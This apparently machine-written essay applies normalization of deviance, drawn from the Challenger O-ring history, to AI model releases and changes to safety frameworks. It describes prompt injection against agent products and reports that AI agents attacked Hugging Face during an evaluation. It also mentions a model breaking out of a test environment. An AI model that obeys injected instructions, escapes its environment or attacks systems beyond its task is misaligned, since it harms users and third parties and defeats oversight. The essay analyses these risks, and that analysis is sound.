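# Normalization of deviance in AI model release decisions

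## What normalization of deviance is, and how to tell it from learning

Normalization of deviance occurs when people gradually come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal because earlier departures did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in a 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and each time they and their managers had judged it safe to fly again. Writers on aviation, medicine and computer security later adopted the idea, and since late 2025 a few writers have applied it to artificial intelligence.

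The AI version concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few rivals release new ones every few months, and each company tests its models under safety rules it wrote itself. No release has so far ended in catastrophe, and some of the rules have changed. The companies may have learned which early precautions were worth keeping, or they may have grown used to risks they would once have refused to take. The two look much the same from outside, because in both cases a company loosens a rule and releases a model, and nothing terrible happens.

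### Neither crime nor carelessness

When a large organization does harm, people tend to suspect that its managers weighed the gain from breaking a rule against the likely penalty and broke it because the gain was greater. Vaughan discusses this explanation, known as the "amoral calculator" model, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*. Some cases seem to fit. Executives at Ford compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto, a small car, with a monetary value for the lives that would be lost under the existing design. But researchers have seldom tested the model. One review Vaughan cites examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

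Vaughan expected NASA to be another such case. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the official report made it seem there had been "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". More than a year into the work, she checked three of the most controversial alleged rule violations against NASA's written procedures. She reports in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) that all three complied. She dropped her hypothesis and concluded that the accident came from mistake, not misconduct.

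NASA's engineers inspected the recovered boosters every time, traced each anomaly (a result that the standard in force did not expect or allow) to a cause, fixed it, and defended their analysis before reviewers whose job was to find flaws in it. Plain negligence therefore does not describe what happened either. What changed was how the engineers interpreted the damage. They first treated an anomaly as a raised risk and then, after analysis, as an acceptable one. The first time they accepted damage, they set a figure for how much was tolerable. Vaughan found that once the next flight returned safely, that figure became a precedent for flying with more of the same damage.

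On Vaughan's evidence, the people at NASA were following their own rules, a fact that popular retellings tend to leave out. Schneier's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* repeats a much-quoted definition in which people grow so used to a deviant practice that they no longer see it as deviant, even though they "far exceed their own rules for the elementary safety". The difference matters for AI because a developer accused of drifting can reply that it followed its own procedures to the letter. NASA could truthfully have said the same, and that would not have answered the criticism.

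It also exposes a weakness in the concept. If everyone obeyed the rules, they deviated largely from what outsiders thought, after the accident, the rules ought to have been. That standard doesn't work for a company that has had no accident, because a critic could call any decision deviant by imagining a stricter rule. The fair comparison is with what the developer wrote down before it saw the results.

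### How a frontier model comes to be released

Developers now write a lot down. To build a model, a developer first trains a network on an enormous body of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. During this process, staff test what the model can do with exam-style questions, programming tasks and break-ins on simulated computer networks. Red-teamers, whose job is to make the model misbehave, attack its safeguards. Outside testers sometimes get access too, for as long as the developer allows.

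Staff then compare the results with the company's safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. A framework typically covers dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stated safeguards or a halt. If the model has reached a threshold, or might have, the developer adds the safeguards. It describes the tests and the remaining risks in a system card, the report it publishes with the model. Senior managers, often with advice from an internal safety group, decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

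Every step requires judgement. A score may land just short of a threshold, or a model may do something odd that nobody had designed a test for. Someone has to decide whether it matters, often with a launch date approaching. The easiest comparison is with the previous model, which was released and did no visible harm. Using that model as the baseline can be sensible, but it is also how NASA gradually came to tolerate more damage.

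### Four mechanisms and the evidence for them

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to the drift that preceded the Challenger disaster, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019. The paper draws four mechanisms from the literature on such failures and claims that all four are present in AI development.

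Production pressure is pressure from schedules, money or rivals to proceed rather than stop. Its most damaging effect is to shift the burden of proof. At NASA, those who wanted to launch once had to show that it was safe, but by the eve of the Challenger launch, those who wanted to wait had to show that it was not. Barkett and colleagues say that the burden has shifted in the same way at AI companies, under competition among a handful of laboratories and between the United States and China. They cite four works for this, but three date from 2014 to 2018, before frontier models had much of a commercial market, so those three may have predicted the shift but could not have observed it.

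False assurance from prior success means taking the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. For example, a model passes its tests and causes no trouble in use, so the developer concludes that both the model and the tests were sound. The developer then starts from that conclusion when assessing the next, stronger model.

Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from those who decide, without anyone hiding it. The shuttle had so many parts that senior reviewers depended on what each engineering group told them about its own parts. Barkett and colleagues expect the same where safety researchers, product teams and executives work separately. As evidence, they cite researchers who left AI companies complaining that products came before safety. These complaints fit production pressure better, because a researcher who resigns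 for that reason is usually describing leaders who heard the concern and went ahead.

Independent oversight erodes when a regulator grows so close to an industry that it stops checking for itself. Boeing employees, acting as representatives of the US aviation regulator, did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX, and managers at the regulator overruled their own engineers. AI developers likewise define, run and enforce the tests that are supposed to constrain them. The parallel is good but limited, because "erosion" implies that oversight was once strong, as it was in aviation, and Barkett and colleagues describe AI oversight as embryonic.

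The argument shows, at best, that the conditions for drift are present. The paper acknowledges that it has no conclusive evidence of drift, and that departures of researchers and revisions of safety policies fit an organization that is learning under difficult conditions as well as they fit one that is drifting. It also acknowledges that AI companies are far more alert to their own risks than NASA or Boeing were. Its three cases all ended in disaster, so they can illustrate how drift works but not how often it ends badly, and there are no commission reports on companies that relaxed a rule and were right to do so. A review cited in the paper found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, across 33 studies, but people who study normalization of deviance tend to look where they expect to find it.

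Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test based on when a company revises its policies. If the company is learning, revisions should follow new safety information, such as an experiment, an incident, or a better way to measure a danger. If it is drifting, they should follow competitive events, such as a rival's launch. Researchers would code whether each revision in successive safety frameworks and system cards tightens or loosens the rules, then compare the results with a timeline of both kinds of event.

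This is worth doing but harder than it sounds. Rivals launch models so often that almost any revision will follow a launch by a few weeks, so an analyst has to check whether revisions cluster after launches more than chance would predict. The direction and timing of a revision can also support different conclusions. In the paper's account, drift should make the rules more permissive and learning should qualify or strengthen them, yet good evidence sometimes justifies a looser rule, as when a test turns out to have measured the wrong thing. A company also chooses which reasons it publishes, but if it cites a safety finding, an outsider can at least check whether the finding existed before the change.

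### How little a clean record proves

False assurance is the only mechanism whose size anyone can work out with arithmetic. A clean record is evidence of safety, but very weak evidence about rare events. Barkett and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they call the step from "no disaster yet" to "safe" logically invalid.

Suppose that every release carries the same chance of disaster, *p*, and that the releases are independent of one another. The chance that *n* releases in a row all pass off safely is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest *p* that such a record leaves open at 95% confidence, set that expression equal to 0.05 and solve:

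*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The ceiling is about 22% after 12 clean releases and about 12% after 24. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 clean releases, more than any company will make in decades at the present pace.

These figures are ceilings, so 22% is not an estimate of the likely risk of a release. The shuttle flew 24 times without a loss before the Challenger disaster. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate of about 1.5%, far below the 12% ceiling. A vehicle with that loss rate has about a 70% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely. The clean record that seemed reassuring in 1985 was therefore the most likely result for a shuttle with that loss rate.

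For AI the calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that every release carries the same risk. Successive shuttle flights tested roughly the same machine, but each new frontier model is a different machine, more capable than the last. Releasing a model that can't help anyone build a weapon provides no evidence about the risk of releasing a later one that can. In a made-up example where the first release has a 1 in 10,000 risk and the risk doubles with each release, there is about a 64% chance that the first twelve releases all go safely. The thirteenth carries a risk of 41%, nearly twice the ceiling that the equal-risk formula gave after twelve.

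Nobody knows whether the risk doubles, or even whether it rises. Safeguards also improve, and if they improve faster than capabilities grow, the next release is safer than the record suggests. The record can't show whether this is happening because it covers only older models. It is much better evidence about everyday faults, since millions of people using a model for a month will run into most of its common defects. But a history of releases without serious incidents is nearly useless for judging the risk of the rare, severe outcomes that safety frameworks are meant to address.

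### How people treat a near miss

Most people don't do this arithmetic, and experiments suggest that they treat near misses much like successes. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines near misses as events in which chance played a role in averting failure. In its first study, participants rated a manager whose project ended in success, a near miss or failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as well as the successful one.

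In a further experiment, participants operated a simulated rover day by day for payoffs, with data on past failures and estimates of wheel damage. One group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, and that group took more risks. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. People count a near miss as a success, so the situation feels safer. Some of the added risk-taking may be reasonable, since past survival is some evidence of safety, but by the arithmetic above, a few survivals should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk.

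A near miss can also make people more cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied when near misses lead to complacency and when they prompt action, using hazards such as hurricanes and a storm that threatened an oil rig. People relax if they see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but take precautions if they see it as one that almost did. An AI developer who finds that a model broke out of a test environment and did no damage can describe the incident either way.

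Peter Madsen, a business professor, studied in-flight anomalies from two decades of unmanned NASA missions. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), he found that staff were less likely to report near misses when NASA's safety climate was poor, and that reporting improved when the agency put safety above other goals. A short list of incidents may therefore mean that little went wrong, or that people had stopped reporting problems.

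The laboratory experiments tested individuals in a single session, so they don't demonstrate normalization in Vaughan's sense, which takes years and involves a whole organization. They do suggest that one part of it, the false assurance, is an ordinary human habit that can be explained without a special corporate culture.

### Agent products and the wait for a disaster

That habit worried the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who applied Vaughan's phrase to AI in a December 2025 essay. He wrote about agent products, in which a language model reads emails, web pages or code and then acts on a user's behalf. Such products are open to prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in the text that the model reads, and the model may carry them out. Vendors know that the models are unreliable but let their output trigger serious actions anyway. This usually goes well, so over time they drop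 the human checks. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes Rehberger's diagnosis that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

Willison, a programmer who writes widely on language models, had wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused economic harm serious enough to make headlines. In January 2026, his *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* forecast a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year, at worst a worm that would spread from one programmer's software packages to the next. He counted himself among those at fault. He gives these agents almost complete control of his computer, and every time nothing goes wrong, he thinks, "oh, it's fine". This is a clear first-hand account of false assurance. In July 2026, AI agents did attack Hugging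 Face, a company that hosts AI models, but they were OpenAI's own agents in the middle of an evaluation, which is a different failure from the one he forecast.

Both men were writing mainly about how vendors and users come to trust a product, not about a company's decision to release a new model. Agent products also often have no written standard against which to measure a departure. Rehberger can show that people are taking a risk, but showing that they have come to accept more risk than they once would have requires comparing what they accepted earlier with what they accept now.

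### Five questions for each case

For release decisions the before and after often exist in public, in frameworks, system cards and incident reports. Five questions bring them out.

1. What was the standard? This means the rule or expectation in force before the results came in, preferably in the developer's own words. A standard that critics supplied afterwards doesn't count.
2. What departed from it? It may be a model that behaved in a way the standard did not allow, or a developer that skipped or shortened a step it had promised.
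3. Who accepted the departure, and on what evidence? Tests of the new model are worth much more than the good record of the old one.
4. Did the next decision take it as the baseline? A single exception, however unwise, is only an exception. Normalization requires a later decision that starts from where the exception ended.
5. Did safety information or a rival's move come in between? Often both did, within weeks of each other. Then it helps to ask whether the safety information would have justified the same change if the rival had done nothing.

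## Challenger: how O-ring damage became an accepted risk

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster was a stack of fuel-filled steel segments that workers connected at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings ran around each connection, called a "field joint", to keep the burning gas inside. Putty in front of the rings protected them from heat. When the motor lit, the pressure would push the primary ring into the gap and seal it. If that ring failed, the secondary ring behind it would take over.

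According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. A written NASA rule from 1977 also required most flight systems to be able to survive a failure and still end the mission safely. The standard therefore required both that no gas touch the rings and that the back-up work.

Engineers found a problem with the booster joints before the shuttle flew. In a 1977 test, they filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The joint opened by as much as 0.052 inch, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close under pressure. The opening loosened the O-rings just when they needed to seal. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed and called leaving the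 design unchanged "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos of protest, in 1978 and 1979, and investigators found no reply to either.

In 1980 NASA listed the joint as critical but redundant, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but it had a back-up, the secondary O-ring. In the same entry, NASA acknowledged that it did not know whether the secondary ring would seal once the pressure passed about 40% of its maximum.

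### The first erosion and the first acceptance

On the second shuttle flight, STS-2, in November 1981, hot gas eroded 0.053 inch of a primary O-ring that was a little over a quarter of an inch thick. Inspectors never found deeper damage in a field joint on any recovered booster. Managers did not mention the damage at the senior review before the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

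After more tests in 1982, Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work and stopped listing the joint as redundant. The joint now broke NASA's rule on back-ups, so officials waived the rule a week before STS-6 flew in April 1983. Several of them still believed that the joint had two working seals in all but the worst cases.

Erosion returned on flight 41-B in February 1984, in a field joint and in a joint around a booster's nozzle. NASA's response followed a sequence that Vaughan, in her 1996 book, found repeated in the history of the joint. A signal of potential danger appears, NASA officially acknowledges the danger, engineers review the evidence, NASA officially accepts the risk, and the shuttle flies.

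A charred O-ring on flight 41-B was a warning sign, and Thiokol acknowledged it by filing a problem report. Its engineers then calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by 0.090 inch at most. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion still held, which gave them a margin of about 5%. On 30 March the senior review accepted the possibility of some erosion, and flight 41-C launched a week later. The original standard allowed no gas to reach the rings, but in practice up to 0.090 inch of erosion was now acceptable.

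When NASA accepted the O-ring damage, it also ordered Thiokol to study the joint. Thiokol was supposed to finish by the end of May 1984 but did not give its final answer until August 1985, after eight more shuttle flights.

One of NASA's precautions made the damage more common. Before each launch, workers checked the seals by forcing air between the two rings. NASA raised the air pressure in steps to make sure the putty was not hiding a leak. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and hot gas could reach the rings through them. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with ring damage rose from 12% to 56% after the first increase and to 88% after the next. Witnesses from Thiokol and Marshall told the Commission that they had known about this effect. They kept the higher pressure to be sure that each joint had passed its test.

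### Cold weather and a burnt back-up ring

Flight 51-C lifted off in January 1985 with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. In two field joints, gas got past the primary ring before it had sealed, a fault engineers call blow-by. In one of these joints, heat reached the secondary ring for the first time. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who inspected the boosters, found the grease between the rings as black as coal. He considered blow-by much worse than erosion of a ring that had already sealed, because gas rushing past a moving ring removes rubber faster.

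In February Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made blow-by more likely and that it could recur on the next flight. Thiokol judged the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". For the senior review, Marshall cut an 18-page analysis to one page and left out temperature. Marshall also cited the review for 41-C, held almost eleven months earlier, as grounds for acceptance, which documents that the earlier acceptance had become the baseline for the later one.

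Thiokol followed up by testing how cold affected the rings. In tests reported that June, its engineers compressed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart at about the speed at which a joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. Thiokol estimated that in a real joint, the secondary ring had little chance of sealing after the first third of a second.

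Later that month Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had flown in April. The primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The secondary ring had lost 0.032 inch. This was a much stronger warning sign than the one after 41-B, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded more strongly by imposing a launch constraint. The constraint formally barred further flights until staff had either solved the problem or found sufficient reason to fly anyway. Reviewers blamed the leak check, which workers had run on that joint at too low a pressure to expose a bad ring. Mulloy accepted this explanation and waived the constraint, and flight 51-F launched on 29 July.

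Sally Ride, an astronaut who sat on the Commission, later asked Mulloy why the erosion model should be trusted for the field joint when it had failed so badly for the nozzle joint. Mulloy answered that the field joints already had the higher-pressure check. His answer addressed what had gone wrong on 51-B, but not whether anyone understood the joints well enough to predict the next failure.

Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems open for six months or more, and Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem while its engineers were still looking for a fix. Marshall staff marked it as closed on 23 January 1986, which Mulloy later called a mistake. Five days later Challenger flew with neither a constraint nor a waiver on record. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, reviewed the reports the booster project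 had sent him and told the Commission that the project had not logged O-ring erosion as an anomaly because it did not consider it one.

### Vaughan's three causes

Vaughan attributes this gradual acceptance partly to the culture of the work group, the engineers and managers at Marshall and Thiokol who dealt with the joints. They made many decisions together over several years, and by 1985 they shared a theory of how erosion happened, a figure for the worst case, and a precedent for flying despite the damage. In *System Effects*, she adds that the shuttle was really an experimental vehicle and that many parts had anomalies on every mission, so erosion did not stand out as a warning the way it does to anyone who knows about the accident.

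Her second cause is the culture of production, meaning the beliefs about cost, schedules and good engineering that the group shared with the rest of NASA and its contractors. This cause includes production pressure. NASA's selection officials had chosen Thiokol in 1973 largely for its low cost, and they considered the technical flaws critics found in its proposal easy to correct. The shuttle flew five times in 1984 and nine times in 1985, so reviews came faster than engineers could analyze the evidence. For example, flight 51-G took off eight days before Thiokol opened the ruined joint from 51-B. The culture also valued measurement and procedure, so a calculated erosion limit looked like sound practice.

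Structural secrecy, the third, explains much of what senior officials did not know. The two highest levels of review never learned that Mulloy had imposed a launch constraint. Vaughan found the process less deliberate than it sounds in a summary of the book that the US health agency AHRQ wrote for hospitals. The summary describes a tendency toward secrecy within silos and a culture in which people explained away or dismissed unwelcome test results. But Thiokol and Marshall investigated the results at length, and in August 1985 their managers showed NASA headquarters every known case of O-ring damage.

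The August briefing is also a problem for Vaughan's account. The managers concluded it by recommending that flights continue while work on a fix sped up, and headquarters let them continue. The Commission found that the history the managers presented was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. Structural secrecy can't explain this decision, because headquarters had the information. The managers' reassuring conclusion probably mattered more than the history they presented.

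### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight. Thiokol's engineers were alarmed, and that evening they held a conference call with NASA managers at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, because no shuttle had flown with colder O-rings.

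Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get more data on the rings since October. Another participant pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also had blow-by, which seemed to count against cold as the cause. Boisjoly had seen the hardware from both flights and knew that the damage after the cold one was far worse, but he could support this only with photographs and his own judgement.

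Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature, and that Thiokol was proposing to invent one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. The managers cited tests in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inch cut out of it. They also reasoned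 that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary failed, although NASA had stopped counting the secondary as a dependable back-up more than three years earlier.

The burden of proof reversed during this call. Lund told the Commission that he and his colleagues were used to defending their claim to be ready to fly, but now found themselves trying to show that the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Nobody could have, since even a badly flawed joint holds most of the time. If engineers have to prove that a disaster will happen before anyone will delay a launch, launches will almost never be delayed.

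The demand for numbers was also uneven. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* records that NASA's risk assessments for the shuttle as a whole were qualitative, with quantitative analyses only for particular subsystems. Mulloy's position had some support from two tests at 30°F in which an O-ring had sealed under rising gas pressure, but those tests used a laboratory device rather than a real joint. The managers treated these results as reassuring and gave less weight to the engineers' evidence from boosters that had flown, because nobody had quantified it.

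Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the officials above Marshall in the chain of approval, did not hear about the argument. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to pass it on, and Mulloy considered it a booster matter that the booster managers had settled. Gene Thomas, the launch director, later testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation. No one thought to invite a safety or reliability engineer to the call, as the Commission noted in a chapter on NASA's "silent safety program".

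### Evidence that nobody put together

The engineers had better evidence than they realized. During the call, people compared only the flights on which field joints had suffered damage. Those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. They left out the flights without damage, most of which had been warm.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
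|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

One of the 20 warmer flights lost its boosters at sea, so nobody knows whether its joints were damaged. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest is about 1 in 300. That figure makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because investigators chose the dividing line after seeing the results. The calculation needs only school mathematics and a list of past flights, but the Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done such an analysis.

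Challenger's O-rings were at about 31°F (−1°C) at launch, 22 degrees colder than on any previous flight. Statisticians who later fitted a model to data from the earlier flights estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic field-joint failure at that temperature, and about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. Both figures are uncertain, especially the one for 31°F, because it required extrapolating far below the temperatures of earlier flights.

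The lower end of the estimate implies that Challenger had roughly a seven in eight chance of surviving the launch. If it had survived, the engineers who objected would have looked wrong, and 31°F could have served as the new precedent.

### Managers' odds and engineers' odds

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

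Engineers also disagreed among themselves about the risk. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 and engineers at Marshall at 1 in 300, while NASA's management claimed 1 in 100,000. Experience with solid-fuel rockets supported the higher estimates, since 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights had failed. Feynman thought that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not as low as 1 in 1,000.

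Feynman also objected to how officials described safety margins. They said that the O-rings had a "safety factor of three" because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. He compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, he argued, because its design allowed for no cracks.

Feynman found the same "gradually decreasing strictness" in the main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. NASA first required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the time it wanted to certify. Then some turbine blades cracked, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds, which left no margin. Officials defended this by counting only a broken blade as a failure and treating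 cracks as a maintenance problem. The engines and boosters had different manufacturers and technical histories, so it is harder to blame the accident on a few reckless people in the booster project.

### Mistake, misconduct or power

Like Vaughan, the Rogers Commission found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted increasing risk, apparently because they "got away with it last time". Vaughan and the Commission disagree about what the managers knew and why they went ahead.

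The Commission called the decision to launch flawed. It concluded that the waivers had compromised flight safety, that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to please a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission found that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. People have argued since about whether the managers knew of the hazard and went ahead, which would be misconduct, or merely should have known, which would be a mistake.

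Vaughan says the official report got both the facts and their interpretation wrong. In a passage of her book quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she treats rule violations as essential to misconduct, so it mattered to her that the three alleged violations she checked had complied with NASA's procedures. But the Commission also cited a NASA requirement that managers bring launch constraints to Aldrich's level, and Marshall's managers did not bring this one. They may have misunderstood the requirement, but they do not seem to have followed it.

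Testimony from Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, suggests that managers knew better. While his colleagues in Utah talked privately, he told Mulloy and Reinartz that he could not understand how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, the lower limit for which the motor was supposedly qualified. He said that if something went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

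Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this reading absurd, because so much propellant barely cools overnight, however cold the parts around it become. McDonald had the better argument, but that doesn't prove Mulloy was arguing in bad faith. Mulloy also testified that McDonald, in his first comment on the conference line, asked Thiokol to consider that the secondary ring was in position to seal. Hardy took the comment as a point in favour of launching.

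Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex systems, argued that power explains the launch better than culture does. The engineers advised against launching, but their managers and their customer wanted to go ahead, and the advice changed in half an hour. His argument is a persuasive account of that evening, and it fits the Commission's finding that the managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer.

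The explanation that managers overruled engineers fits the years before the launch less well. Thiokol's own engineers prepared the case for flying after mission 41-B and again after 51-C, and nobody had to overrule them. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly in normal conditions. Vaughan's account also includes the role of power, but mainly that of top administrators, whose budget and schedule decisions shaped the culture in which the engineers worked.

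Perrow's explanation is stronger for the second half of 1985, when the shared view of the joint was breaking down. In July Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that the company had "mistakenly accepted" flying without fear of failure, and that a field-joint failure could cost lives. He asked for a dedicated team but did not ask for a halt to flights. In October another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays to the team's work. He came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, but he told the Commission that he had not said so "to the right people". By then some of the engineers who knew the damage best no longer saw it as normal, but they lacked the authority to stop a launch.

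The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the managers knowingly gambled, the threat of punishment might deter others from doing the same. Vaughan argues that such deterrence focuses on consequences and ignores how people form the preferences they act on. A manager who believes that a flight is safe has no reason to fear a penalty. Replacing that manager may not help either, if the successor inherits the same reviews and precedents. In 2003, with different people in charge, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after accepting another recurring anomaly, foam that broke off the fuel tank during launch.

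## Changes to developers' safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

AI developers publish their safety frameworks, so anyone can compare versions and see which promises have changed. NASA loosened its O-ring standard in internal reviews, and the public learned how only after the Challenger accident. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, first proposed such frameworks, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By the end of 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Seven of the twelve have since published at least one revision.

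### How to count broken-off promises

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of framework versions so far. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, broke each framework into commitments, defined as statements in which a developer binds itself to a practice, in wording as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". For twelve pairs of consecutive versions, Zhu looked for each old commitment in the new text, then for new commitments that had no predecessor. This produced 710 entries.

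A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who carried it out, how strongly it bound the developer, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" counted as material, but renumbering a section did not.

Zhu then checked each change against the developer's own account of the revision, usually a changelog or a blog post. A change was classed as announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the account mentioned the kind of commitment but not the direction or substance of the change, and silent if the account did not point to the change at all. Microsoft, for example, used to promise a review of its framework every six months and now promises one every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting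 the update cadence", which is a partial announcement because a reader can't tell that the interval doubled.

If a revision makes *M* material changes, of which *P* are partly announced and *S* are silent, its silent revision rate is:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the rate exists only for the other eight pairs. Those eight contain 392 material changes, of which 134 were partly announced and 118 were silent. The strict rate is therefore 64% and the lenient rate 30%.

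### Which way the commitments moved

Developers materially changed 306 existing commitments. In 230 of these cases (75%), they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This share stays between 67% and 78% if any one developer is left out. Loosening outnumbered tightening in nine of the twelve pairs.

| Developer | Pairs traced | Loosened | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) |
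|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 63% |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 | no account |

The 75% figure excludes commitments that developers added. With those included, about 48% of all material changes were loosenings. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, and without those mixed cases the 75% falls to 70%. The figures show that when developers altered an existing commitment, they usually weakened it, but not that the frameworks became weaker overall. That would require judging, for each framework, whether the new commitments make up for the weakened ones, which can't be determined by counting changes.

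Nor did every revision go the same way. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026, it strengthened ten commitments and weakened six.

### Silence, and what structural secrecy can explain

On the strict measure, developers left 70% of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy could explain some of these omissions. The people who write a changelog know which changes they intended to make, but they may not notice what else changed when colleagues rewrote a section. However, overlooked changes should be as likely to strengthen a framework as to weaken it, so this would not explain the difference between the two rates.

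Zhu therefore prefers a different sociological explanation, decoupling. In this theory, organizations maintain a formal structure for outsiders that differs from what they do internally, so they describe what they add and say less about what they relax.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the two earlier percentages. On the lenient measure, developers left 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings unmentioned, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The earlier percentages differ because some announcements mentioned a change without giving its direction. Developers mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but they were more likely to leave out the direction when the change was a weakening.

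Zhu's test of the strict gap (p = 0.022) also treats the changes as independent, although they come from only eight revisions. In a cruder check that compares results by revision, weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight. This would happen by chance about 4% of the time if direction made no difference. Several of those revisions contained four or fewer strengthenings.

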